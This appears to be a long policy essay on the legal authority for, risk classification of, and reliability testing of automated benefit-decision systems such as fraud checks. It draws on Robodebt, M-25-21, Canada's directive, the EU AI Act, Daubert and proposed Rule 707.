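Even where a statute lets a machine decide, fixed rules can conflict with the agency's duty to exercise discretion. Common-law courts allow an agency to adopt a policy for handling many similar cases, but the House of Lords held in *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1970) that the agency must remain willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. Otherwise it unlawfully "fetters" its discretion. An agency that uses a program with fixed rules does this unless the program's designers provide a way to refer unusual cases to an official.

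The Office of Parliamentary Counsel warns that Senate committees look for this problem in automation clauses. Its examples of decisions that take judgment include whether a person has made reasonable efforts and whether to start an investigation. The fraud check would make the second decision if its flags automatically opened investigations.

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows an authority to issue a binding individual decision entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor latitude in judging whether the legal conditions are met. This general rule would not govern a German version of the fraud check, because social benefits have their own procedural code. Section 31a of that code's tenth book allows full automation unless there is reason for an official to handle the case, and it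 does not expressly exclude discretionary decisions. It does require the authority to consider significant facts that a claimant provides and the automatic process would miss.

In France, an authority may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval. The Constitutional Council set this limit in its decision of 12 June 2018. Senators had challenged a 2018 data-protection law that let authorities base some individual decisions on an algorithm alone, arguing that the government would be handing its rule-making power to the machine. The Council upheld the law because the authority would still define the rules and criteria in advance. The authority also has to understand the system well enough to explain to each person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it processed their case.

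A fraud model that the vendor retrains each year could meet the French condition if the agency tests and approves every new version. A model that adjusts itself after each investigation could not be the sole basis for stopping a payment. Germany's section 35a would lead to a different result in some cases because it bars even a simple, unchanging program from exercising discretion. This protects claimants whose circumstances nobody foresaw, but the French rule is more useful for statistical models.

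New Zealand has considered a much broader permission. In *Govt pushing law change to allow AI to make benefit decisions*, Crimp describes a bill that would let the Ministry of Social Development approve an automated system to make "any decision" or exercise any power under specified provisions, "with appropriate safeguards". The ministry said it did not plan to use generative AI. Parliament debated the bill under urgency, so no select committee examined it or heard from the public.

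### Robodebt

The best-documented case of an automated system operating without legal authority is the debt-recovery scheme known as Robodebt, which Australia's welfare administration piloted in 2015 and extended nationally in 2016. Its computers compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency, Centrelink, with the annual income employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures did not match, the agency asked the person to explain the difference, often from years earlier. If the person did not reply or could not find old payslips, the system divided the tax office's total evenly among the fortnights it covered and recalculated the benefit from that average.

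Entitlement, however, depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. For example, a simplified benefit might pay A$500 a fortnight. A recipient can earn A$100 without losing any of it, and every dollar above that reduces the benefit by 50 cents. A casual worker earns A$1,600 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims nothing, then has no work for the other half of the year and correctly claims the full benefit. Her employer reports A$20,800 for the year, without saying when she earned it.

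| Per fortnight in the half-year on benefit | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0 | 800 |
| Benefit due | 500 | 150 |
| Benefit paid | 500 | 500 |
| Supposed overpayment | 0 | 350 |

Over 13 fortnights, averaging produces a debt of A$4,550 for someone who owes nothing. It is accurate for people with steady earnings, so it did the most harm to casual workers, students and others who moved in and out of work. Such errors come from the averaging itself, since every figure in the example is correct and the program does what its designers intended.

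Staff had used averaging before, but they had also obtained records from employers. Robodebt largely left that work to recipients and raised the number of cases from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. The law required the government to show that a debt existed, but the scheme in effect shifted the burden of proof to recipients by treating an old discrepancy and a missing payslip as enough to establish one.

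The deeming clause in section 6A could not make the demands lawful, because the section lets a computer make only decisions that the head of the department may make. She had no power to demand money based on an average that did not show what anyone had earned in a given fortnight. An official who did the same calculations by hand would also have acted unlawfully.

Government lawyers had raised the problem in 2014, before the scheme began, but the proposal that ministers approved the next year omitted it. From 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The agency neither appealed nor changed the scheme, and the rulings were not public. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the agency cancelled it, which left the court with nothing to decide.

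The next challenger was Deanna Amato. The government had taken her tax refund of about A$1,700 to pay an alleged debt, which the agency later recalculated from her real earnings as A$1.48. This time the case reached an outcome. In November 2019 the government conceded that the information behind the demand could not have satisfied a decision-maker that she owed the money, and the court made orders by consent. The concession applied to every debt based on averaging alone. In May 2020 the government said it would refund A$721 million for 470,000 debts.

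A class-action settlement added A$112 million in compensation. Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved it in 2021, called the episode a "shameful chapter" in public administration. In July 2023, a Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal" and described how officials had avoided or suppressed the legal advice. Former recipients then used the Commission's evidence to reopen the settlement. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, the largest class-action settlement in Australian history.

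The practice was legally flawed before automation extended it to many more people. A lawyer could have found the defect in an afternoon by comparing one sample calculation with the statute, and at least two lawyers did so before the first letter went out. An agency planning a system like the fraud check should have a lawyer write down which section authorises each consequence of a flag and what facts that section requires, then keep the note where later managers can find it.

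### Australia's response in 2026

Holmes had recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a body to monitor and audit them. The government agreed to consider a framework, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a public consultation that ran from November 2024 to January 2025. In July 2026, the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* included a plan, led by the Attorney-General, to "develop a framework" for automated decisions in federal agencies. The announcement contained no draft rules or deadline.

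A month later parliament widened the use of automation in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) described the new power as covering administrative tasks such as processing claims and payments. But Edward Santow, a former human rights commissioner, and Sarah Sacher pointed out in an article for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) that the bill expressly allowed a computer to make decisions involving discretion and evaluative judgment, which could include what support a person needs. The bill also replaced the usual internal review of such decisions with a power for the agency's chief executive to step in.

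An amendment in July 2026 required the chief executive to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. This helps people find out about a system but doesn't limit what the system may decide. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) lists no further amendment on automation, and parliament passed the bill on 19 August. Three years after the Commission's report, Australia had given a large agency more authority to automate before settling the general rules for using that authority.

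Independent MP Kate Chaney introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill on 7 September. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) describes a single standard for the federal government. Agencies would have to disclose where they automate decisions, people could override high-risk ones, and anyone affected would have a quick route to review. Chaney's main example was a tool that had set older people's home-care funding for most of a year. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reported that staff could not override the tool's result even when they believed it was wrong.

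Under the bill, agencies would still need to find authority to automate in other laws. A machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) describes the bill as regulating automation that other laws authorise, without creating a new power to automate. The bill would also generally forbid agencies to automate discretionary judgments, with some exceptions, according to the summary. OPAX, which tracks Australian legislation, records no progress after the day the bill was introduced. Of the five earlier Chaney bills it lists, four have dropped off the parliamentary agenda and one is still pending.

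Robodebt was already unlawful, so a ban on unlawful automation would have added little. The disclosure rules might have helped more. If the agency had been required to publish its method in 2016, any welfare lawyer could have compared its income averaging with the fortnightly test in the statute, and the government would have found it harder to keep the question out of court for three years.

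## Sorting decisions by what is at stake

An agency with legal authority for its fraud check must still work out which safeguards the check needs, because a lawful system can wrongly flag thousands of people. Several governments classify automated systems by how much harm a wrong decision could do, and require stricter safeguards for the classes that could do more harm. Regulators have long treated medical devices this way, requiring far more evidence for a pacemaker than for a tongue depressor.

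### The American memorandum

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) sets the current rules for US federal agencies' use of AI. This memorandum, M-25-21, comes from Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees the agencies' management. It defines AI as "high-impact" when the output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on certain interests, including civil rights, privacy, health and safety, and access to housing, credit, jobs and critical government services.

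Agencies must presume that 15 kinds of use are high-impact, including detecting fraud against government services and determining whether someone keeps a benefit. But the presumption applies only if the system's output is a principal basis for what the agency does. A fraud flag that stops payments plainly meets that test. If the flag only prompts a letter asking for payslips, the agency could argue that the letter has no significant effect. An official would have to make that argument in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency would have to publish a summary. Having an official confirm each flag would not by itself stop the system from counting as high-impact.

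An agency with a high-impact system must do seven things:

1. Test the system before use, under conditions that reflect the real world. An agency that cannot see the vendor's code can run test cases and check the answers.
2. Write an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose, data, costs and effects on civil rights, and compares its benefits with the existing process. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk.
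3. Monitor the system for harm and for changes in its performance.
4. Train the staff who act on its output.
5. Provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
6. Offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
7. Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

The chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary. Without a waiver, the agency must safely stop using a high-impact system that does not comply.

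Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. The agency must still follow the seven practices where practicable and, when possible, let people opt out. The exemption makes it easier to try a system before committing to it. But a wrongly stopped payment harms a claimant as much in a pilot as in full use, so the agency would do better to pilot its fraud check without letting the flags affect anyone's payments.

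M-25-21 creates no rights for the public, so claimants cannot enforce it. It does not bind the state agencies that run unemployment insurance and many other US benefits. It also excludes software that follows only human-written rules, so a federal agency could have run Robodebt's income averaging without applying any of its seven practices.

### The deadline of April 2026

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance details for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include helping to review colonoscopies and breast exams. It had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not comply. NASA said its one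 high-impact system had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed unfinished monitoring plans and no completed independent review.

Five departments (Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation) had posted no updated inventory and did not reply. They may still have met the deadline, since an agency can comply before it updates its website. But Homeland Security was using an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people from photographs, and the public could not tell whether the app met the minimum practices.

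Other agencies reclassified some of their systems. The Department of Energy moved two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory from high-impact to not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. These changes may well be correct, since an office assistant is rarely a principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights, but they also exempted the systems from all seven practices around the time of the deadline.

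### Canada's points system

Canada's federal departments calculate the class from a questionnaire. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to complete the questionnaire and publish the results before it puts an automated system into use. The directive covers any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgment, including rules-based systems, so it would have applied to a system like Robodebt in Canada.

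The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points deducts 15% from its risk score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum risk score, determines the impact level.

| Level | Score | Typical effects | Who may decide | Outside review | Staff training | Approval |
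|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Brief and reversible | Software alone | None | None | None |
| II | 26–50% | Short-term, probably reversible | Software alone | At least one expert | Documentation | None |
| III | 51–75% | Ongoing, hard to reverse | A person | At least one expert | Documentation and courses | Department's top official |
| IV | 76–100% | Permanent | A person | At least two experts | Recurring courses, with checks on completion | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

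At Level II and above, departments must also tell people in advance that the decision will involve software. At Levels III and IV, they must also publish a description of the system. These requirements come from the 2023 text, which the government has since amended. Later guidance from the Government of Canada (2025) still requires at least one expert at Levels II and III.

Suppose the fraud check scores 90 risk points. That is 53%, or Level III, so a person must make the final decision. If the agency also earns 62 mitigation points by adding audit trails and data checks, its score falls to 76.5, or 45%. The system is then at Level II, where software may stop payments without an official making the final decision.

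The score also depends on factors other than the stakes. Questions about data carry up to 55 points, slightly more than the 52 for the system's impact. A system with maximum points for impact and type of decision, but none elsewhere, would score 60 out of 169, or 36%, which is only Level II. No real benefits system would score zero on data, but simple software and clean data can still lower the level assigned to a system that severely affects people.

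The rule for unknown answers is harder to defend. A department that does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets the least credit, but for risk questions it means that an unknown answer counts as the lowest risk. If the agency could not answer risk questions that would have added 10 of its 90 points, it would score 80, or 47%, and drop to Level II without any mitigation.

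### Europe's list of uses

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies a system by the purpose its provider (usually the vendor) intends for it. Its high-risk list includes systems that decide who gets benefits or a university place, assess the risk of reoffending, help examine asylum claims, or assist judges.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include an example that closely matches the fraud check, in which a system flags benefit applications for possible fraud and an official then investigates and decides. The Commission classes the system as high-risk despite the official's involvement, because a flag can lead to further scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal. The guidelines are a consultation draft, but this part follows closely from the Act's wording.

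A provider can exempt a listed system that performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, improves work a person has already finished, or compares finished decisions with past patterns. Software that translates applications would qualify. The Act never allows the exemption for systems that profile people, so the fraud check would not qualify. Profiling means automatically evaluating personal matters such as someone's finances, reliability or behaviour.

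Sorting systems by purpose produces some odd boundaries. A system that checks claims for tax relief falls outside the benefits category, even if a family depends on the relief. The credit-scoring category excludes software for detecting financial fraud, so a bank's fraud detector can fall outside a class that includes a benefits agency's fraud detector.

Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document the design, and meet standards of accuracy and data quality. The agency that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, and make sure the data it supplies are relevant. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, suspend use and report if a serious risk appears, and tell people when it uses the system to help make decisions about them. Public bodies must register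 their use in an EU database and assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that a law delaying them came into force six days before that date. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the duties for listed uses now start on 2 December 2027. A system already in use by then is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

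An agency that installs the fraud check in January 2027 could therefore run it for three years and seven months, and wrongly flag about 17,500 people, before the high-risk duties apply. Data protection and national administrative law would still protect those people.

### American states

New York's Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government Act, or LOADinG Act, was originally one of the strictest state laws. As signed in December 2024, it barred agencies from using automated systems to deliver public assistance without meaningful human review, and required them to assess each system at least every two years. An amending law of February 2025 appears to have replaced most of this with narrower duties. The state's technology office must keep an inventory of AI systems, agencies must disclose the automated tools they use in employment decisions, and the use of AI may not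 reduce state workers' existing rights. Summaries of the 2024 version may therefore overstate the law's protection of benefit claimants.

Since 2024, Connecticut agencies have had to check, before using an AI system, that it will not cause unlawful discrimination. A 2025 Texas law creates a class of "heightened scrutiny" systems, which make consequential decisions autonomously or are a controlling factor in them. Being a controlling factor is probably a harder test to meet than the federal test of being a principal basis, so a fraud check that only advises officials could fall within the federal class but not the Texas one.

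### Where the schemes disagree

| Version of the fraud check | M-25-21 | Canada | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statistical model's flag prompts a letter | Presumed high-impact, but the agency could argue otherwise | Covered, level depends on score | High-risk |
| A statistical model's flag stops the payment | High-impact | Covered, level depends on score | High-risk |
| A fixed rule stops the payment | Not covered | Covered, level depends on score | Probably not covered |

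The largest disagreement is over whether to cover software that only executes rules people wrote. The AI Act's preamble and M-25-21 exclude it, while Canada includes it. For benefits, Canada's broader scope is the better choice, because Robodebt used a simple rule and hundreds of thousands of people still received unlawful debts. Fixed rules are easier to check, which is an argument for lighter safeguards.

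All three schemes consider rights and safety, but only Canada's includes reversibility in its description of each level. The European Commission must consider reversibility when it adds a use to the list, but providers do not have to when they classify a particular system. M-25-21's definition does not mention reversibility, so a payment that the agency can restore within a day may fall into the same class as an irreversible eviction.

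The three schemes give even less weight to scale. None defines its classes by the number of people affected, though in Canada a large number of clients is a reason to repeat the questionnaire more often. A letter that takes up a claimant's afternoon may be a minor burden for one person, but 4,900 such letters take up about 2,450 working days of honest people's time a year.

### Why systems end up in the lower class

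In the United States and Canada, the agency that wants the system also chooses its class. In the EU, the provider decides whether its own product qualifies for an exemption. A high class brings tests, outside reviewers and delay, while a low one may require only a form. Officials can choose the wrong class even in good faith. An official who believes that her staff think carefully about each flag can conclude that the flag is not a principal basis for their decisions, without measuring how often they disagree with it.

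A 2023 California law required the state's technology department to list every high-risk automated decision system in state government. The department asked nearly 200 state bodies, and the news organisation CalMatters reported in 2025 that none had declared one. Yet around the end of 2020, the state's unemployment agency had stopped payment on about 1.1 million claims after commercial software flagged them as suspicious, and more than half of those claims were legitimate.

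Under the American rules, lowering a system's classification is easier than getting a waiver. A waiver requires a specific justification and a new certification every year, while a lower classification requires at most one written determination. FedScoop described only one waiver in use, for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that the Department of Energy did not classify as high-impact.

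Publishing the classification helps. Canadian departments publish their questionnaire results, and a European provider that exempts its system must still register it and document the reasons, which national authorities can demand to see. The European Union simplified this registration in 2026 but kept it. But someone still has to read the entries and have the power to overrule them. In the United States, the chief AI officer can raise a system's class at any time, but that officer works for the agency. An outside auditor would be a more reliable check if it re-examined a random sample of the systems that agencies put in the lowest class, as tax authorities audit some returns that look unremarkable.

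### The cost of the safeguards

Many businesses object that these schemes slow down useful tools. According to the IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, more than 110 EU-based companies and other stakeholders lobbied for a two-year pause on the high-risk rules. Their complaint about timing was fair, because the Commission missed its February 2026 deadline for the guidelines and the technical standards were also late. A vendor cannot easily design a product to meet unfinished standards. But the delay is a reason to finish the standards rather than drop the classes.

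The American experience also weakens the objection. Vought's memorandum tells agencies to cut "bureaucratic bottlenecks", yet it keeps many of the previous administration's safeguards. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that agencies had been working on such practices since March 2024, two years before the deadline.

Testing a system before using it delays its benefits. In the earlier example, a working fraud check gains the agency 10 million a year and a failing one loses it 30 million. Six months of testing and review would cost the agency 5 million in lost gains if the system works. If the system fails and the agency would otherwise have taken a year to notice, a review that catches the failure saves 30 million. Ignoring the cost of the review itself, the delay is therefore worthwhile if the chance of failure is above one in seven.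 The same delay would not be worthwhile for software that sorts incoming post, where a mistake wastes a few minutes. Canada's Level I accordingly requires no outside review, training or special approval.

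## Proving that the system is reliable enough before use

M-25-21 requires an agency to test its fraud check before use, but it doesn't specify how many claims to test or set a maximum error rate, and neither do the Canadian directive and the EU's AI Act. Courts have faced a similar problem since the 1920s, when one side in a trial has wanted to rely on a new instrument whose error rate was unknown.

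### The lie detector

In 1922 James Frye stood trial in Washington, D.C., for the murder of a doctor. He had confessed and then withdrawn the confession. William Marston, a psychologist, measured Frye's blood pressure during questioning and concluded that he was innocent. Marston believed that lying takes effort, which raises blood pressure in a different pattern from fear of the test. *Frye's Backstory* (2014), a history of the case, reports that by one account the trial judge looked through Marston's papers for five minutes and excluded the result the next day.

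In *Frye v. United States* (1923), the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion of expert testimony about an early lie detector test. It wrote that a new technique passes through a "twilight zone" between experiment and proof. Courts should admit it only once the underlying principle has "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". The court looked for acceptance among physiologists and psychologists. The choice of field matters because the people who sell or operate an instrument nearly always accept it.

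The court had good reason to be doubtful. Around the time of the trial, John Larson, who pioneered police use of lie detectors, wrote to Marston about people who had lied without an appreciable change in blood pressure. But general acceptance is only indirect evidence that a technique works. Forensic examiners accepted microscopic hair comparison for decades, and in 2015 the FBI admitted that its examiners had made erroneous statements in at least 90% of the trial transcripts it had reviewed by then.

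In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (1993), a case about whether a drug for morning sickness caused birth defects, the US Supreme Court replaced general acceptance with a broader test for federal courts. The judge has to assess reliability, and the Court suggested five things to consider:

- whether anyone can test the technique, and has done so
- whether other scientists have reviewed it and journals have published it
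- its known or potential error rate
- whether standards control how people operate it
- whether the relevant field generally accepts it

No factor is decisive, and the Court set no maximum error rate. Many states kept the *Frye* test. Neither test has led courts to admit polygraph results widely. According to *Frye's Backstory*, 29 states excluded them altogether as of 2014, 15 admitted them if both sides had agreed beforehand, and only New Mexico admitted them routinely.

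In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld a military rule barring polygraph evidence from courts-martial. Edward Scheffer, an airman, had failed a urine test for methamphetamine but passed a polygraph test in which he denied using drugs. The rule prevented him from telling the court-martial about the polygraph. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that there was "simply no consensus that polygraph evidence is reliable". He cited one estimate from laboratory studies that a common form of the test was about 87% accurate, and another from field studies that it did little better than a coin toss. An agency should similarly expect to be asked whether a vendor measured its accuracy figures on tidy sample files or on real claims.

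Four justices who agreed with the result noted that the government was inconsistent in calling polygraphs too inaccurate for a court-martial while using them to make vital security decisions about its own staff. Thomas answered that the government used them mainly to screen employees and, to a lesser extent, in investigations, but not as evidence at trial. That answer assumes that screening can tolerate more error. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, a 2003 report by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, gives an example in which 10 of 10,000 employees are spies. A test set to catch eight of them would also fail about 1,600 innocent employees. As with the fraud check, false positives far outnumber correct detections mainly because the base rate is low.

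### Software that interprets mixed DNA

Swabs from a gun often contain DNA from several people, and an analyst may be unable to tell by eye whose DNA is whose. Programs such as STRmix and TrueAllele compare many possible combinations of contributors and then calculate a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the mixture is if the suspect contributed to it than if a stranger did.

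*United States v. Gissantaner* (2021) concerned a pistol that Michigan police found in a chest belonging to Daniel Gissantaner's housemate. Gissantaner could not lawfully possess a gun because he had a felony conviction. STRmix, a DNA-analysis program, attributed about 7% of the DNA on the pistol to him, with a likelihood ratio of 49 million. A district judge excluded the result, but the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit applied the *Daubert* factors and reversed. Scientists had tested the program and published more than 50 peer-reviewed articles about it, and many laboratories used it. In one study, researchers compared DNA mixtures with the DNA of 300,000 people who had not contributed to them. The program wrongly pointed towards inclusion about 1% of the time, mostly with low likelihood ratios.

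It was harder to establish whether the tests of STRmix covered a DNA sample like the one in Gissantaner's case. In 2016 a council of scientific advisers to the president had found such software well established only for mixtures of up to three people in which the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA. Gissantaner's supposed share was far below that. STRmix's developers and 31 laboratories had since responded by pooling their results on 2,825 mixtures. More testing was the right response, although tests by people with no stake in the program would have been better evidence.

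A 1% error rate also has different consequences when an agency checks many claims for fraud. Gissantaner was one suspect, and other evidence already connected him to the house. If an agency applied a test with the same error rate to 98,000 honest claims, it would wrongly flag 980 people.

In *State v. Pickett* (2021), New Jersey prosecutors used TrueAllele to link Corey Pickett to a fatal shooting, and his lawyers asked for the program's source code. The developer replied that its published validation studies were enough and that reading the 170,000 lines of code would take eight and a half years. It offered an inspection under tight restrictions, including a possible $1 million liability for leaks. The state's appeals court ordered the prosecution to give defence experts the code under a protective order before the trial judge decided whether to admit the results.

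A validation study may never reveal a fault that appears only in unusual samples. The court had examples of what testing can miss. A coding fault in STRmix had affected 60 cases in Queensland, Australia. When outside experts read the code of New York City's own DNA program, they found an undisclosed function that discarded some of the data.

An agency buying a fraud check should secure in the contract the right to test the system and inspect its code. Testing shows how often the system errs. The code can show why it errs and whether any of its rules conflict with the statute. A statistical model's code is less informative, so reviewers also need its training data.

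### Proposed Rule 707

Federal Rule of Evidence 702, which governs expert testimony, applies when an expert relies on AI, but it doesn't clearly apply when a police officer runs a facial recognition program without knowing how it works and tells the jury the result. In 2025 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts evidence rules for the federal courts, proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee voted 8–1 to publish the proposal for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting.

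The first version covered all "machine-generated" evidence except the output of simple scientific instruments. Most commenters found the term too broad, so the committee's revised text of May 2026 covers only artificial intelligence. If a party offers an AI system's output without an expert, and Rule 702 would apply to the same conclusion from a human witness, the party must show that the output:

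1. will help the judge or jury;
2. is based on "sufficient facts or data";
3. comes from reliable principles and methods; and
4. reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

The party offering the evidence ordinarily needs an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In "exceptional circumstances" a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The party must also give the other side reasonable notice. The rule exempts facts so well established that a court can accept them without proof.

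Under a draft note to the rule, a judge should examine whether the training data represented the people involved in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether others can reproduce or audit its output, and whether evaluators independent of the developer have had access to it. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the court should usually find that the party relying on it has not shown it to be reliable. The party can still overcome this by having an expert explain the training and by proving a low error rate. That seems a sensible compromise, since doctors prescribe some drugs on the strength of good trials even though nobody fully understands how they work.

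The revised rule is not law. The committee decided in May not to advance it, and it would need a new round of public comment. Baker Botts counted more than 70 written comments on the first version. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) said any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee then scheduled an October symposium to consider, among other things, whether the rule was necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

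Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would instead extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). Witnesses generally cannot repeat what another person told them, so they could not repeat what ChatGPT told them either, unless an exception applied. The committee had thought the hearsay rule a poor fit because nobody can cross-examine an AI system. Bellin's proposal may suit trials because judges already know the hearsay rules, but an agency would get more from the committee's note, which lists things it can check before buying a system.

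### From evidence to decisions

These tests govern evidence in court. They don't determine whether an agency may install a fraud check, and American benefit hearings don't have to follow them. In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), a former construction worker lost part of his disability claim after an expert testified about how many jobs he could still do, relying on private surveys that she refused to hand over. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that her refusal did not automatically make her testimony insufficient.

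Still, the reasons for asking these questions are stronger when the machine decides. Jurors who hear a DNA result also hear the defendant's account and the cross-examination. Under the draft note to Rule 707, the judge should consider telling them not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. When an automated flag stops a payment, the claimant has none of these safeguards before losing the money.

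An agency could object that it can restore a payment more easily than a court can give back years in prison. This is a fair reason to require less proof for a flag that only prompts a letter. The agency could also object that these rules protect jurors who might be overawed by science, whereas its own officials are specialists. This objection is weaker, because the officials may specialize in benefits and know little about the software, as in Arkansas.

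Of the *Daubert* factors, testing, error rates and operating standards carry over almost unchanged. Peer review needs a substitute, because few journals would publish a test of one agency's fraud model. The agency can instead pay an outside statistician to repeat the vendor's test. General acceptance carries over least well. If thirty agencies have bought the same product and none has measured its errors, their purchases are evidence of good marketing. (Australian officials had used income averaging for years before Robodebt.)

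The agency also has to set a maximum error rate, which *Daubert* does not do. It should set this limit before seeing any results and base it on what happens when a case is flagged. The 1.9% error rate, at which half the flags are correct, might be low enough if a flag leads to a request for payslips, but the limit would need to be much lower if a flag stops a payment.

### How many claims to test

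Suppose the agency runs the system on *n* claims that it knows to be honest, and the system flags none of them. The true false-flag rate *f* may still be above zero. If the claims are a random sample, the chance of seeing no false flags is (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-f)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad f=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

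If a system makes no errors in n independent tests, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A vendor who reports no errors in 30 tests has therefore ruled out only error rates above about 10%.

| False-flag rate to rule out | Honest test claims needed, with no false flags | Honest people flagged each year at that rate |
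|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 4,900 |
| 1.9% | 157 | 1,862 |
| 1% | 299 | 980 |
| 0.2% | 1,497 | 196 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 98 |

These samples are small for an agency that handles 100,000 claims a year, so it would be hard to believe such an agency if it said it lacked the resources to test 299 of them.

A test that allows no false flags will also reject many good systems. A system with a true false-flag rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of flagging none of 299 honest claims. The agency can allow some errors if it tests more claims. To show a rate below 1%, it needs 473 honest claims if it allows one false flag and 628 if it allows two. To show a rate below 5%, it could test 300 honest claims and allow up to eight false flags. A system with a true rate of 2% would pass that test about 85% of the time. The fraud check in the example would almost certainly fail any test for a rate below 1%, because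 its 5% rate would produce about 15 false flags in 299 honest claims.

Much of the uncertainty that agencies complain about comes from small trials. If a system wrongly flags 5 of 100 honest claims, its true false-flag rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 2% to about 11%, roughly the range that made it so hard to choose between delegating and piloting. With the same proportion of errors among about 1,800 honest claims, the range would shrink to between 4% and 6%.

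For these calculations, the agency needs claims whose true status it knows. Its old files may wrongly record honest people as fraudsters, so it should investigate a fresh random sample. If 2% of claims are fraudulent, about 306 claims would yield 299 honest ones on average. To measure how much fraud the system misses, the agency would have to investigate about 15,000 random claims to find 300 frauds. If it can afford only one of these measurements before launch, it should probably measure false flags, since those harm honest claimants.

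The vendor must not have used the test claims to build the system, and it should not get unlimited attempts. A system with a true error rate of exactly 1% has a 5% chance of passing the 299-claim test. If the vendor could test that system on 14 new samples and report only the best result, it would have about an even chance of passing.

### Errors that fall on one group

A low overall error rate can hide a high error rate for one group. Suppose the system wrongly flags 10% of honest claims from a group that makes up 5% of claimants, and 0.5% of everyone else's. The overall false-flag rate is then 0.975%, which meets a 1% limit. But the group receives 490 of the roughly 956 false flags a year, more than half.

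To rule out a false-flag rate above 1% within that group, the agency needs 299 honest claims from the group, none of them falsely flagged. A random sample would need about 5,980 honest claims to include 299 from the group on average, and about 6,600 to be fairly sure of including that many. If the agency knows who belongs to the group, it can draw 299 of their honest claims directly. It needs another 299 for each further group it wants to check.

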